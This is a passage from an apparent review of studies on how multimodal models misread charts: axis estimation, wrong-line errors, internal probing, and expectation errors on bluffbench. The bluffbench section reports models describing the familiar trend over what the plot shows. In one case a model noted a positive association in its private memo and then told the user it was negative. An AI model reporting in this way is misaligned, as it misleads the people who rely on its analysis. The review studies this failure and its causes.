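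An error at this stage affects every value the model reads afterward. If a model reads the ticks on the electricity chart as 5 GWh apart instead of 10, it will misread the values for both towns even if it locates the points perfectly.

Razeghi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Plot Twist*, tested whether models that did well on ChartQA could answer more elementary questions about the same charts. They wrote 218 questions about 70 real plots from ChartQA, such as how many bars a chart has, what its largest or smallest value is, and where an axis begins or ends. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 57.9% and GPT-4V scored 58.0%. On ChartQA's original questions about those plots, which usually involve more reasoning, they scored 67.4% and 64.0%. A model could therefore answer a harder-looking question about a chart without reliably identifying the chart's basic features.

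The 57.9% reflects estimation as well as finding the right element, because finding the largest value on an unlabelled bar chart requires estimating it. Razeghi and colleagues tested Gemini Pro Vision on a second set of simple, computer-generated charts. It scored 52.6% under strict grading and 73.7% when the graders allowed an error in proportion to the range of values, so about two fifths of its wrong answers were near misses. It scored 88.5% on pie charts, which had their values printed on them, and 37.1% on scatter plots, where the questions were about the extreme points and the ends of the axes.

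These tests took place in April 2024, and the later CharXiv scores suggest that current models make far fewer errors with tick labels. *Plot Twist* is still a good reason not to infer basic skills from a high score on complex questions.

### Matching lines, colours and segments

Choosing the wrong line was the most common error on PolyChartQA's hardest questions. Efat and colleagues examined a third of the human-written questions that all nine models had failed. Depending on the model, 21–26% of the errors came from choosing the wrong line, 15–26% from misreading a value and 15–21% from using the wrong panel. Together, wrong lines and wrong panels caused more of these errors than misread values did. The shares may differ on easier questions.

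*Do MLLMs See What We See?* classifies a broader range of errors. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL on a version of the VLAT with new data, which prevented the models from recalling answers to the original charts. They asked each of the 53 questions five times, with the options in a different order each time. Each model had to choose an answer, explain it in up to five sentences and give coordinates for the places it had looked at. The researchers then sorted the models' 309 wrong answers by cause.

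They started from an earlier study of people's mistakes, which had produced categories for misunderstanding the question and misreading the chart. Some of the models' errors did not fit, so they added two categories that they call machine-specific barriers:

- Visual reasoning barriers: the model reads the relevant parts of the chart but draws the wrong conclusion. It might read A as 79 and B as 60, then say that A is smaller.
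- Coherence barriers: the model contradicts itself, or its answer changes when the options are in a different order.

One response from Claude shows both. Asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea, Claude put South Korea at 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten slower countries, but the list included China and Vietnam, both of which it had read as 16.8. It then answered 11. Removing those two countries leaves eight, the correct answer. A person who read the explanation could have corrected the result without looking at the chart.

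People also contradict themselves, so "machine-specific" is best read as "absent from the earlier study of people". The researchers also had to rely on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers. GPT-5 made 135 of the 309 errors and was only 49% accurate, but Yang and Chen found that it correctly answered nearly 80% of a difficult selection of the original VLAT questions. Something in the newer study's set-up may have lowered its score.

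All four models had trouble with charts made of coloured segments. Claude scored 46.7% on pie charts and 72% on stacked bars. Qwen, the best model overall at 86.4%, scored 66.7% and 52%. The researchers suggest that these charts are hard because the model must both identify a segment by its colour and judge its size. The test has only three questions about pie charts and five about stacked bars.

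Colour alone can't explain the result, because Qwen scored 100% on the choropleth map, which uses shades of colour to represent values. Most segments in a stacked bar also start partway up, so a reader has to find both ends and subtract. Claude's errors on pie and stacked bar charts were largely misread values, which suggests that measuring the segments was at least as much of a problem as telling them apart.

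### Missing thin or overlapping marks

A model can also leave out part of the answer. In the Sankey task from *Chartography*, every model in the July 2026 evaluation failed because it reported the largest flow into a sector but not the three thinner ones.

An omission like this is hard to notice because everything the model reports is true. In a Sankey diagram, readers can check for one by adding up the flows into a sector, which should equal the sector's total. If the figure prints that total and the flows the model lists add up to less, the model has missed a flow or misread a value.

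*Chartography* gives another example with a wind rose, a circular chart that shows how often the wind blows from each direction. The task was to name the three directions with the most wind above 8.5 metres per second. The correct answer was south, south-southwest and west, but one model answered south, south-southwest and southwest. It focused on one side of the chart and missed the long segment to the west.

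Shrinking an image is unlikely to explain most of the omissions on Chartography, although it can make a thin band disappear. Half of the benchmark's images are at most 990 pixels wide, and most current services accept images of that size without reducing them. The models of that time could evidently miss a mark that was in the image they received. They also had no zoom tools, which a later section covers.

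Models often miss information in other scientific figures. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science figures, four categories account for 83–93% of errors: overlooking evidence, miscounting, selecting the wrong value or feature, and misunderstanding the figure's conventions. Arithmetic and similar calculation errors make up only 4–11%. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) describes earlier tests on scatter plots from materials science, in which models recovered the axes and legend but produced incomplete or inaccurate data tables. The results were worse for denser plots.

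### What reduces these errors

Sending one panel per image has the most direct support. In Efat and colleagues' test, the proprietary models scored 27 to 37 points higher with the relevant chart alone than with the merged image. But the person has to choose the right panel and include any legend or axis it shares with other panels.

Enlarging parts of a figure helps less if the model doesn't know what to look for. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 57 questions, and adding enlarged sections to the full figure helped little. When they instead told the model which object and experimental conditions to use, without revealing the value, it got 13 more questions right. Two other models improved most when they received both the enlarged sections and the hints. "What was Brook's electricity use in 2020, the dashed orange line in panel (b)?" is therefore a safer question than "What was electricity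 use in 2020?". The hints in the experiment were always correct, and a wrong one could lead the model to read the wrong line.

A model can also do some of this work itself. Efat and colleagues told models to describe each panel, break the question into steps, answer it, and then check the result. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the human-written questions to 71.1%, from 65.7% when it was simply asked the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 2 points, and GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Pixtral-12B gained less than 1. The description also shows which panel the model chose.

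The case for direct labels is less certain. Writing "Brook" beside its line removes the need to match a colour in the legend, and models read text better than marks. Printed text can also influence their answers strongly. When Razeghi and colleagues put the correct answer in a scatter plot's title, GPT-4V's score rose from 40.3% to 79.4%, and a wrong answer there lowered it to 32.5%. But the name of a line would help much less than the answer itself. The benefit of direct labels is probably small on simple charts. Niu and colleagues' small models handled changes to the legend well when there were at most three series. Direct labels should help more on a crowded plot, if each one is clearly next to its own line.

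The evidence that distinct colours help is weaker still. OpenAI warns about graphs where colours or line styles vary, and models often choose the wrong line, but neither fact shows that changing the palette would help. Nor does the comparison of chart types in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, because pie charts and stacked bars differ from other charts in more than colour. A proper test would be to redraw the same data in different colours and ask the model the same questions. Anyone with the plotting code can do this for their own figure, and if the answer changes with the palette, the model is probably confusing the lines.

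## Estimating values from axes

After finding the right line, a model has to estimate the line's height from the axis if the figure doesn't print the value. GPT-4-class models did this badly. The models of 2026 do it much better, but many of their estimates are still too rough to use in further calculations.

### From a position to a value

To read a value from an axis, one needs two labelled ticks. Suppose the ticks have the values v₁ and v₂ and lie at the pixel positions p₁ and p₂, and the mark lies at p. The mark is then this fraction of the way from the first tick to the second:

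f = (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the value is

v = v₁ + f × (v₂ − v₁)

Brook's point lies six tenths of the way from 30 to 40, which gives 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 36 GWh. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the formula changes to

v = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^f

On a logarithmic axis, a point halfway between the ticks for 10 and 100 stands for 10 × 10^0.5, or about 31.6. Reading the axis as linear gives 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55, which is 74% too high. The error is largest, at 86%, about a third of the way from the lower tick to the upper one, and is zero at the ticks. A model that treats every axis as linear can therefore do well on a logarithmic chart if the questions are about points on labelled ticks.

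On a linear axis, a given error in position causes a larger percentage error when the value is small, whereas on a logarithmic axis it causes the same percentage error everywhere. If successive powers of ten are 100 pixels apart, reading a value to within 5% requires locating its position to within about 2 pixels, and reading it to within 2% requires an error of less than 1 pixel.

### When the data labels are missing

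In *ChartBench*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2023) drew charts from the same tables with and without data labels, and asked models the same kinds of questions about both. For questions that required a number, they accepted answers within 5%. They left out questions about years and months, because a 5% margin on a year such as 2020 would allow an error of about a century.

For the other tasks, the model had to judge two statements about a chart. One was true, and the other contained a wrong value taken from elsewhere in the same chart. The model got credit only if it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one, so random guessing would score 25%.

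| Task | GPT-4V, labels | GPT-4V, no labels | GPT-4o, labels | GPT-4o, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a number | 82.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge a stated value | 72.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Judge an overall feature, such as the maximum | 72.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Judge a comparison | 67.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Judge the type of chart | 92.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

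Without labels, GPT-4V gave an acceptable number less than a fifth as often as with them. It scored 7.5% on stated values, which is below the guessing rate, because it often gave the same verdict on both statements. Accuracy on comparisons fell much less, and GPT-4o did slightly better on them without labels, which fits the earlier point that a comparison doesn't require the axis. Most of the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that each is based on only about 40 questions. GPT-4o's gain on comparisons could therefore be due to chance, but the drops on values are far too large for that.

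High scores on ChartQA are weak evidence that a model can estimate values from axes, because *ChartMuseum* found that a model could answer most of ChartQA's questions from the text in the chart. *ChartMuseum* also describes a chart on which estimating is the wrong approach. Its vertical axis is too coarse for anyone to read exact values for the unlabelled years, but the value for 2016 is known to be 12. The line slopes down to 2016 and up again afterwards, so the values for 2015 and 2017 must both be above 12. A model that tries to estimate each year's value may get this comparison wrong.

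In *SIMPLOT*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to recover the whole data table behind each ChartQA chart. It scored 90.1 on pie charts and 91.5 on bar charts, but only 71.5 on line charts. Kim and colleagues explain that pie charts mostly print their values as text, whereas a reader has to infer most values in a line chart from the picture. Three smaller models trained to convert charts to tables scored between 82 and 85 on the line charts, so the charts contained enough information for a higher score.

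GPT-4V's high score on bar charts probably comes more from the printed values than from bars being easy to measure. In the pilot test by Hong and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 and Gemini failed to extract precise data from simple bar charts when the values weren't printed.

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) lists several situations in which models misjudge values:

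- In line charts with sharp spikes or drops, models tend to repeat the same value or report a smoother line.
- When a slice takes up more than half of a pie chart, the error in its estimated value tends to be larger than for a small slice.
- A bar of zero height often upsets the values that follow it, especially in grouped and stacked charts, because models copy or interpolate from the neighbouring bars.
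- When the ticks exceed about 100,000, models often miscount the digits, and the answer is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The last of the four errors is the most damaging. It is also the easiest to catch, because a person only has to compare the answer with the ends of the axis.

### How precisely newer models read real figures

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on figures from biology preprints whose authors had also published the underlying data. The researchers calculated the correct answers from those data and excluded panels that printed them. Each of the 1,119 questions was about one value, such as the height of a bar or the median in a box plot. The models received the whole figure, often with many panels, at no more than 1,600 pixels on its longer side.

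| Model | Within 2% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.2% | 62.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, was off by more than 5% on one in eight questions and by 2% to 5% on about one in seven. It did far better than GPT-4o had on ChartBench's unlabelled charts, which were simpler and scored under the same 5% rule. A reading that is 4% off is good enough to describe a result, but not always to use in a calculation.

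Models would probably score lower than this on an arbitrary mark in an arbitrary figure. An AI agent wrote the questions and picked the clearest target in each panel, preferring large marks with space around them. It also read each target's value from the figure and discarded the question if its reading was at least 15% away from the calculated value. This removed figures that the agent had matched with the wrong data, but it may also have removed some that models find hard to read. On the other hand, the study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be more precise.

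Zhang and colleagues found two common patterns in the wrong answers. The first is that models usually recognised logarithmic axes but had trouble reading values between the labelled ticks. One model read a value of 252.59 as 300, which is 19% too high. If powers of ten lay 100 pixels apart, that would be an error of about 7 pixels. The linear formula doesn't explain this answer, because it would have given about 462 between ticks at 100 and 1,000.

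The other pattern is snapping, in which a model reports the nearest labelled tick instead of the value. In one horizontal bar chart, the axis was labelled from 0 to 4, and the bar ended at 4.99, beyond the last gridline. Eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5. Anyone testing a model on their own figures should therefore choose marks well between the ticks, and include one beyond the last tick if the figure has any.

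### The right curve and the wrong value

In the growth-chart task described earlier, the model followed the right curve and read it only half a centimetre too high. *Chartography* suggests several ways models might misread the right curve, including using the wrong tick interval, treating a nonlinear scale as linear, snapping to a printed label and claiming more precision than the chart allows. The first two would usually cause much larger errors than this one. The model also gave the height as roughly 101 to 102 cm, so a reader would have known not to rely on the last half centimetre.

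In the drainpipe task, a model answered 44 feet instead of 30 because it made two separate errors. It extended the curve beyond its plotted range and read about 32 feet instead of 26, then used a made-up formula that added the pipe's 4-foot diameter three times instead of once. Correcting only the formula would have given 36 feet, and correcting only the reading would have given 38, both outside the 29 to 31 feet the expert accepted. Better visual perception would not have been enough, because the model lacked the convention and the formula.

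The models' scores on three-dimensional surface plots were among the lowest in the benchmark. On these plots, a point's height on the screen depends on both its value and how far back it lies, so a reader can't apply either of the formulas above directly. A trained reader follows the gridlines drawn in perspective, but none of the models did this, and their answers were scattered around the true value.

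*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) separates a model's readings of a plot from what the model does with them. A program drew 450 engineering plots, 30 of each of 15 kinds, from known parameters. For each plot, the model had to give one or more final answers and often some intermediate readings, which the study calls checkpoints. A final answer might be the frequency at which a filter starts to block a signal, and a checkpoint might be the height of the curve at that frequency. An answer counted as correct if it was within either an absolute or a relative tolerance, because a relative tolerance alone would be too strict for small values.

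| Model | Correct final answers | Correct checkpoints | Plots with all final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 68.3% | 32.4% |

GPT-4o scored 11 percentage points higher on the checkpoints than on the final answers. Ravishankara takes this as a sign that the model often read the plot correctly but then failed to work out the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored higher on the final answers, so not every final answer can depend on a checkpoint. The checkpoints and final answers cover different quantities with different tolerances, so the gap between their scores only roughly indicates where a model goes wrong.

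Accuracy varied widely with the kind of plot. All four models got every answer right on the straight current–voltage line of a resistor. They did worst on band-pass filters, which pass only a limited range of frequencies. Between 7% and 23% of their final answers were correct, and no model got all the answers right for any of the 30 plots. One of the answers was the width of the range, which requires reading both of its edges and subtracting. If the edges are at 900 and 1,100 Hz and a model reads them as 882 and 1,122 Hz, each reading is only 2% off, but the width comes out as 240 Hz instead of 200, which is 20% too large.

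Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on plots of a signal's frequency spectrum. Those questions mainly asked for the positions of the two strongest peaks, which a model can read directly from the axis, yet only 25–50% of the answers were correct.

A person can use the same method with any chart by asking for the two nearest ticks, how far between them the mark lies, and whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, as well as the value. If Brook's point is six tenths of the way from 30 to 40 and the model answers 38, the error is in the arithmetic if the model placed the point correctly, and in the position if it placed the point at eight tenths. Asking for these steps makes an error easier to find, though it won't necessarily make the model more accurate.

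### Is the fault in seeing or in reasoning?

If models mainly misread the picture, a better image or the underlying numbers might help, but more reasoning won't help much. The reverse is true when they read the picture correctly but reason badly. These two causes of error are hard to separate. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) sorts errors into data, visual encoding and reasoning errors, but notes that the groups overlap. For example, a model may extract the wrong value because it misunderstood what the question required.

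In *CURV*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perception from reasoning by helping GPT-4o with one or the other. They asked it each of 60 randomly chosen CharXiv questions in four ways. GPT-4o answered directly, with human-written visual facts about the chart, after writing out its reasoning, or with both the facts and the reasoning. They also sorted the errors by cause, except those in the direct answers, which left nothing to examine.

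| Condition | Correct | Vision errors | Reasoning errors | Errors in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43.3% | – | – | – |
| With visual facts | 61.7% | 0 | 18 | 5 |
| With written reasoning | 53.3% | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| With both | 86.7% | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The facts alone gave GPT-4o 11 more correct answers, and the reasoning alone gave it 6 more. Together they gave it 26 more, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. This makes sense for questions that require several steps, because a model needs both the right values and all the steps to answer them reliably.

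The last two rows are the most relevant to current models, which usually reason before they answer. Both rows include reasoning, and adding the visual facts reduced errors from 28 to 8, so most of the errors that remained with reasoning came from misperceiving the plot. Bendeck and Stasko's result for GPT-4V is consistent with this, as its score rose from 31% to 87% when it received the data.

The test had only 60 questions, so the difference between 61.7% and 53.3% is five answers, too few to say whether facts or reasoning alone helps more. The people who wrote down the facts may also have chosen the ones that mattered for each question. If so, they did some of the searching and planning as well as reading the plot, and the comparison exaggerates how much of the problem is visual.

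In 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people to compare two marked parts of a chart and judge what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In *Understanding Graphical Perception in Data Visualization through Zero-shot Prompting of Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini the same task on seven kinds of chart. It correctly named the smaller part 81% of the time when only the two marked parts were coloured, 66% when every part was coloured, and 47%, no better than chance, when none was. The data were the same in all three versions. Naming the colours in the question and asking for an explanation raised the first two scores to 87% and 75%, but the third only to 50%.

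Explanations therefore couldn't make up for what the model failed to pick out in the picture. Without colour, the model may have failed to match the labels A and B to the right parts rather than misjudged the parts' sizes, but the error was visual either way. The study also found that people judged percentages more accurately on some kinds of chart than on others, while the model showed no clear difference. Advice about which charts people read most precisely may therefore not apply to models.

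*Chartography* tested the effect of more reasoning directly, by running 12 models at both their default effort and a higher setting. Eleven scored higher with more effort, and the median gain was 4.5 percentage points:

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 29.6% | +15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.4% | 31.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5% | 45.0% | +5.5 |
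| Claude Fable 5 | 29.5% | 34.8% | +5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.6% | 16.5% | +2.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.3% | 16.7% | −0.6 |

The benchmark's researchers read the models' reasoning and found that longer reasoning often kept an early misreading. The model reworked the consequences of the wrong value instead of rechecking the chart. This would explain why the gains from longer reasoning are usually modest, but not why GPT-5.4's score doubled. The benchmark's tasks also require formulas and conventions, which a model might recall or apply better with more reasoning.

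New models have improved accuracy more than extra reasoning effort has. On the November 2026 leaderboard of *Chartography*, GPT-6 Astra was 26 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at their highest effort. In PlotGround, longer answers were not always more accurate. Kimi K3 produced about 5,500 tokens per question and was within 5% on 62.5% of questions, while GPT-5.6 Terra produced about 230 tokens and was within 5% on 82.1%. For reading a single value, switching to a more accurate model is probably better than paying for more reasoning from a weaker one.

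### Where the position is found or lost inside a model

Two studies used activation patching to look for the fault inside open-weight models, whose internal vectors researchers can inspect and change. In this method, researchers run a model on two charts that differ in one respect, such as the location of a point, and copy some of the vectors from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the answer for the first chart, the copied vectors contained the information that decided the answer.

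Tartaglini and colleagues applied this method to the vision encoders of LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. In the first layer, copying only the patches that contained the points changed the answer every time. In deeper layers, this worked less often because the encoder had spread the information about each point across the image. Copying the whole layer then worked better than copying only those patches or only the rest.

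However, the encoder's vectors still contained the information, since the linear probes described earlier recovered a point's coordinates from them with 100% accuracy for all three models. Inside LLaVA-OneVision's language model, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. Inside LLaMA-3.2's, it rose from layer to layer but stayed below the encoder's level. Inside InternVL3's, it remained fairly high throughout.

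The models' answers followed the same order. When asked for the coordinates of every point, InternVL3 was nearly perfect even on crowded plots. LLaMA-3.2 fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision never did better than 60%. This match is the best evidence for Tartaglini and colleagues' view that information about a point's position is lost between the vision encoder and the language model. However, it comes from only three models, which also differ in size and training.

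Knowing the positions was also not enough for every task. All three models, including InternVL3, always counted a single point correctly and always failed with 16 points. Further training on 100,000 examples raised the models' overall accuracy by 19 to 24 percentage points, to between 78% and 86%. The researchers conclude that lack of training can't be the only cause of the errors, and that the models' design may limit them.

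Niu and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 read the value of a bar when they succeed. In one experiment, the second chart was identical to the first except that the bar was one tick taller or shorter. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred the first chart's answer over the second's, and how far the copied vectors restored that preference:

R = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

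Here "original" and "altered" are the model's preferences on the two unmodified runs, and "patched" is its preference after the vectors are copied. R is 0 if the copied vectors have no effect and 1 if they fully restore the preference. Copying the region around the top of the bar gave an R of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Copying the rest of the bar, which was the same in both charts and covered more than twice as many tokens, gave only 0.33 and 0.49. The models read the bar's height mostly from its top, as a person would.

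Another experiment tested whether the models combine height and scale as the linear formula does. Suppose a bar reaches 20 on an axis with ticks every 10. The answer becomes 30 if the bar grows by one tick, 40 if the numbers on the axis double instead, and 60 if both change. The researchers took the vectors for the taller bar from one chart and those for the doubled axis from another, and copied both into a run on the original chart. None of the three charts had 60 as its answer, but InternVL ranked the answer combining both changes above the other three in 99.6% of cases like this, and Qwen did so in 90.8%. Both models therefore represent height and scale separately and combine them inside the language model.

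Copying the vectors for the legend's part of the image had a strong effect in the early layers of the language model and a weak one later, while the effects of the bar's height and the axis scale lasted longer. By the middle layers, the legend's information seems to have moved to the name of the data series in the question. When the researchers restored the legend's vectors early on and then reset the vectors for that name, R fell from 0.97 to 0.54 in Qwen and from 0.91 to 0.70 in InternVL. Resetting the bar's vectors made almost no difference. The models apparently work out early which bar the question is about, and use the height and the scale later.

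One study finds that positions are lost before they reach the language model, and the other finds that the language model uses them. Both findings can be true, because Niu and colleagues kept only charts that both models had read correctly before and after the change. Their results therefore can't show where a failed reading goes wrong. The InternVL models also did well in both studies.

Both studies provide little evidence about the hardest part of reading an axis. Tartaglini and colleagues placed every point at a whole number and labelled a tick at every whole number, so a model could answer correctly by choosing the nearest tick. Niu and colleagues asked for whole numbers on linear axes that started at zero and went no higher than 60. Neither study used logarithmic axes, crossing curves or figures with many panels. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the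 largest models now have, and outsiders can't run such experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The reasons one model read 252.59 as 300 and eight models stopped at the last tick remain unknown.

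## Describing a trend that contradicts expectations

Describing a trend takes less precision than estimating a value. A model only has to identify which way the points slope, and even GPT-4V could usually do that on the VLAT. But the axis labels often suggest the answer, so a model can give a plausible description without using the plot. It makes an expectation error when it reports the trend that the labels or general knowledge suggest instead of the one the plot shows. These errors do the most harm in data analysis, where a surprising pattern may be a discovery or a sign of faulty data.

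### The reversed horsepower plot

Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, came across the problem in 2025 while building an agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code. Couch and Altman (2026), in *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, describe how the team tried to check that the model could see the plots it made. They asked the agent to plot horsepower against fuel economy in mtcars, a small dataset that comes with the programming language R and appears in thousands of online examples. In the real data, powerful cars get fewer miles per gallon. A model that never received the image could have said so from memory, so the team secretly reversed the horsepower column first:

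new horsepower = highest horsepower in the dataset − original horsepower

Subtracting each car's horsepower from 335, the highest value in the mtcars dataset, reverses the relationship between horsepower and fuel economy without changing its strength. The most powerful car gets a new value of 0 and a car with 100 horsepower gets 235, so fuel economy now rises with the altered horsepower values. When Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe a plot of the altered data, all three described a negative relationship.

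The team suspected that the image wasn't reaching the model, and repeatedly changed how their program sent it. Then they had the agent run code that drew between 3 and 10 points in a random colour, which the model could not have predicted. The model correctly reported three cyan points, so the images were arriving and it could read at least a simple one.

### How bluffbench works

Couch and Altman turned this test into a benchmark called bluffbench. A model draws a plot and then describes it, and the answer counts as correct if it reports the actual pattern. Eleven samples use famous datasets, such as mtcars, iris and diamonds, that the team secretly altered. Another 13 use new data whose values contradict the relationship their variable names suggest. Each model attempted each sample three times, for a total of 33 attempts on the famous datasets and 39 on the new ones. As a baseline, the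 team also made plots with neutral names such as "x" and "y".

Posit (2026) gives these scores for the three models from November 2025:

| Condition | Data | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mocked | Famous datasets, secretly altered | About 10% |
| Intuitive | New data with suggestive names | 50–65% |
| Baseline | Data with neutral names | 67–85% |

The intuitive condition is the closest to real work, because people rarely work with famous datasets that have been secretly altered. One of its samples lists weekly study hours and exam scores for 75 students. From the variable names, a reader would expect scores to rise with study time, but the plot shows almost no overall trend and one group, at about 20 to 25 hours a week, with far higher scores than everyone else. All three models mentioned this group in the answers that Couch and Altman published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reported the expected trend,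 saying that more study went with slightly better scores on average.

An answer's style is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In another sample, tree height rises with circumference and then falls. Couch and Altman showed three answers from one model, all of similar length and tone, and only one described the curve correctly.

### Why the January tests pointed to belief

In January 2026, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tested whether newer models could read the same kinds of pattern when the names suggested nothing. The models either drew the plot themselves or received only the finished image:

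| Model | Neutral plot, drawn by the model | Neutral plot, image only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |

The same models largely failed on the altered famous datasets. In one, the team had reversed the relationship between a diamond's weight and its price, and no model ever reported that larger diamonds cost less. Altman and Couch concluded that the models could see the plots well enough, and attributed the failures to expectations the models had learned in training.

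This conclusion is convincing for a reversed slope, because a model that can detect a slope on axes labeled "x" and "y" should also detect it on axes labeled "carat" and "price". But the neutral plots showed simple patterns, such as a rising line or a curve, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model would detect a small irregularity in a crowded plot.

### Attempts to correct the descriptions

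The team had already found that telling a model to look at the plot and ignore its prior knowledge made little difference. They then tried four stronger remedies.

The first was a private memo that the model wrote before answering, describing only what was visible, as if it knew nothing about the subject. This raised the score on the intuitive samples to 92% but didn't help with the famous datasets. In one case, the model wrote in the memo that the association was, surprisingly, positive, then told the user that it was negative.

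The second was extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. The team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the memo instructions and up to 2,000 tokens for thinking. The result was similar, with some improvement on the intuitive samples and none on the famous datasets.

The third was a "model-in-the-middle", in which a separate copy of the same model, with no access to the conversation, described the plot while ignoring the axis labels. The main model received this description instead of the image. The descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually expressed doubt about them or ignored them. In the diamonds example, the copy correctly described a negative relationship and the main model still reported a positive one. This is the best evidence that the errors aren't a vision problem, because the main model already had the right answer in text. It also means that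 converting a plot to text isn't enough to prevent expectation errors.

The last remedy was prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. The inserted text gave the correct description, and the model then contradicted it. Scores rose, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text.

Couch and Altman suggest that models put the appearance of a smoothly progressing analysis ahead of correctness. This fits the transcripts, but the experiments didn't test it directly. There is also a simpler reason to distrust a description that contradicts a famous dataset. Suppose a model is 99.9% certain that horsepower and fuel economy have a negative relationship in mtcars, and descriptions of plots are right 92% of the time. If a description reports a positive relationship, the probability that the data really have one is still only about 1%:

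(0.001 × 0.92) / (0.001 × 0.92 + 0.999 × 0.08) ≈ 0.011

A careful analyst might therefore suspect a mistake in the description or the plot, but would mention the conflict and check the data. The models instead told the user that the plot showed the familiar trend. The calculation also suggests why the intuitive samples were easier. Nobody can be 99.9% certain about the exam scores of 75 unknown students, so the same description should have more influence.

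Telling agents to ignore all context improved their descriptions, but Altman and Couch don't recommend it, because an agent needs labels and background knowledge to judge whether a result makes sense. The model should report the surprising pattern and use that context to question it.

### Charts with random values

Hong and colleagues had found signs of the same problem in GPT-4 and Gemini in early 2024. To keep the models from answering from memory, they redrew all the VLAT charts with random values, adjusted some to give them a trend, and made sure every correct answer differed from the original. They asked each of the 53 questions 120 times with the chart and 120 without it, changing the order of the options.

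Hong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini on questions about charts, with and without the charts, and grouped the questions by chart type and task. GPT-4 did significantly better with the chart in only 18 of the 49 combinations, and Gemini in only 20. If the models had relied on the charts, removing them should have hurt accuracy in almost all 49 combinations.

Some scores were far below what guessing would produce:

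| Question | People | GPT-4 | Gemini | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which Asian country has the fastest internet? | 98% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| In which month of 2015 was oil cheapest? | 97% | 2% | 22% | 25% |
| Which company has the smallest smartphone market share? | 98% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| Which taxi rating was the most common? | 94% | 6% | 13% | 25% |

The scores for people come from the original charts. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model kept choosing particular wrong answers, as one would expect if it answered from knowledge of the real world. In Bendeck and Stasko's test with the original charts, GPT-4V got most questions about highest and lowest values right, but GPT-4 averaged only about 22% on such questions with the modified charts.

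Belief can't explain every low score. The taxi question used invented ratings, so the models had no famous fact to recall, yet GPT-4 chose the right option only 6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues removed the options and asked for a short answer, it was right in all 120 attempts, so the instruction to reply with only a letter may have caused the errors.

A question about unemployment in Indiana is a better example of reliance on memory. The modified map showed a rate between 1.1% and 2.3%. The two models answered the question 480 times without answer options, and they had the map in half of those attempts. Only one answer was correct, and the models' answers were close to the real rate.

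To test the effect of names directly, Hong and colleagues replaced countries, cities, products and parties with labels such as "Country N" and "Party A" on the charts for 40 questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 42.0% overall, and from 4.2% to 36.8% on a chart of support for American political parties. Gemini's overall accuracy rose from 39.0% to 43.1%, but its differences between chart types were not significant.

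GPT-4 got more than half of the questions wrong even without the names, so it must also have had trouble reading the charts or following the instructions. The models Posit tested in January 2026 scored 85% or more on neutral plots. The tasks differ, but this gap in accuracy helps explain why the two studies describe the problem differently. Expectation errors were one of several common kinds in early 2024, but by 2026 models could read simple trends well enough for these errors to stand out.

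### From 9% to 73%

None of Posit's remedies solved the problem on the famous datasets, but newer models largely did. The table shows each model that set a record on this part of bluffbench:

| Model | Release | Correct on altered famous datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
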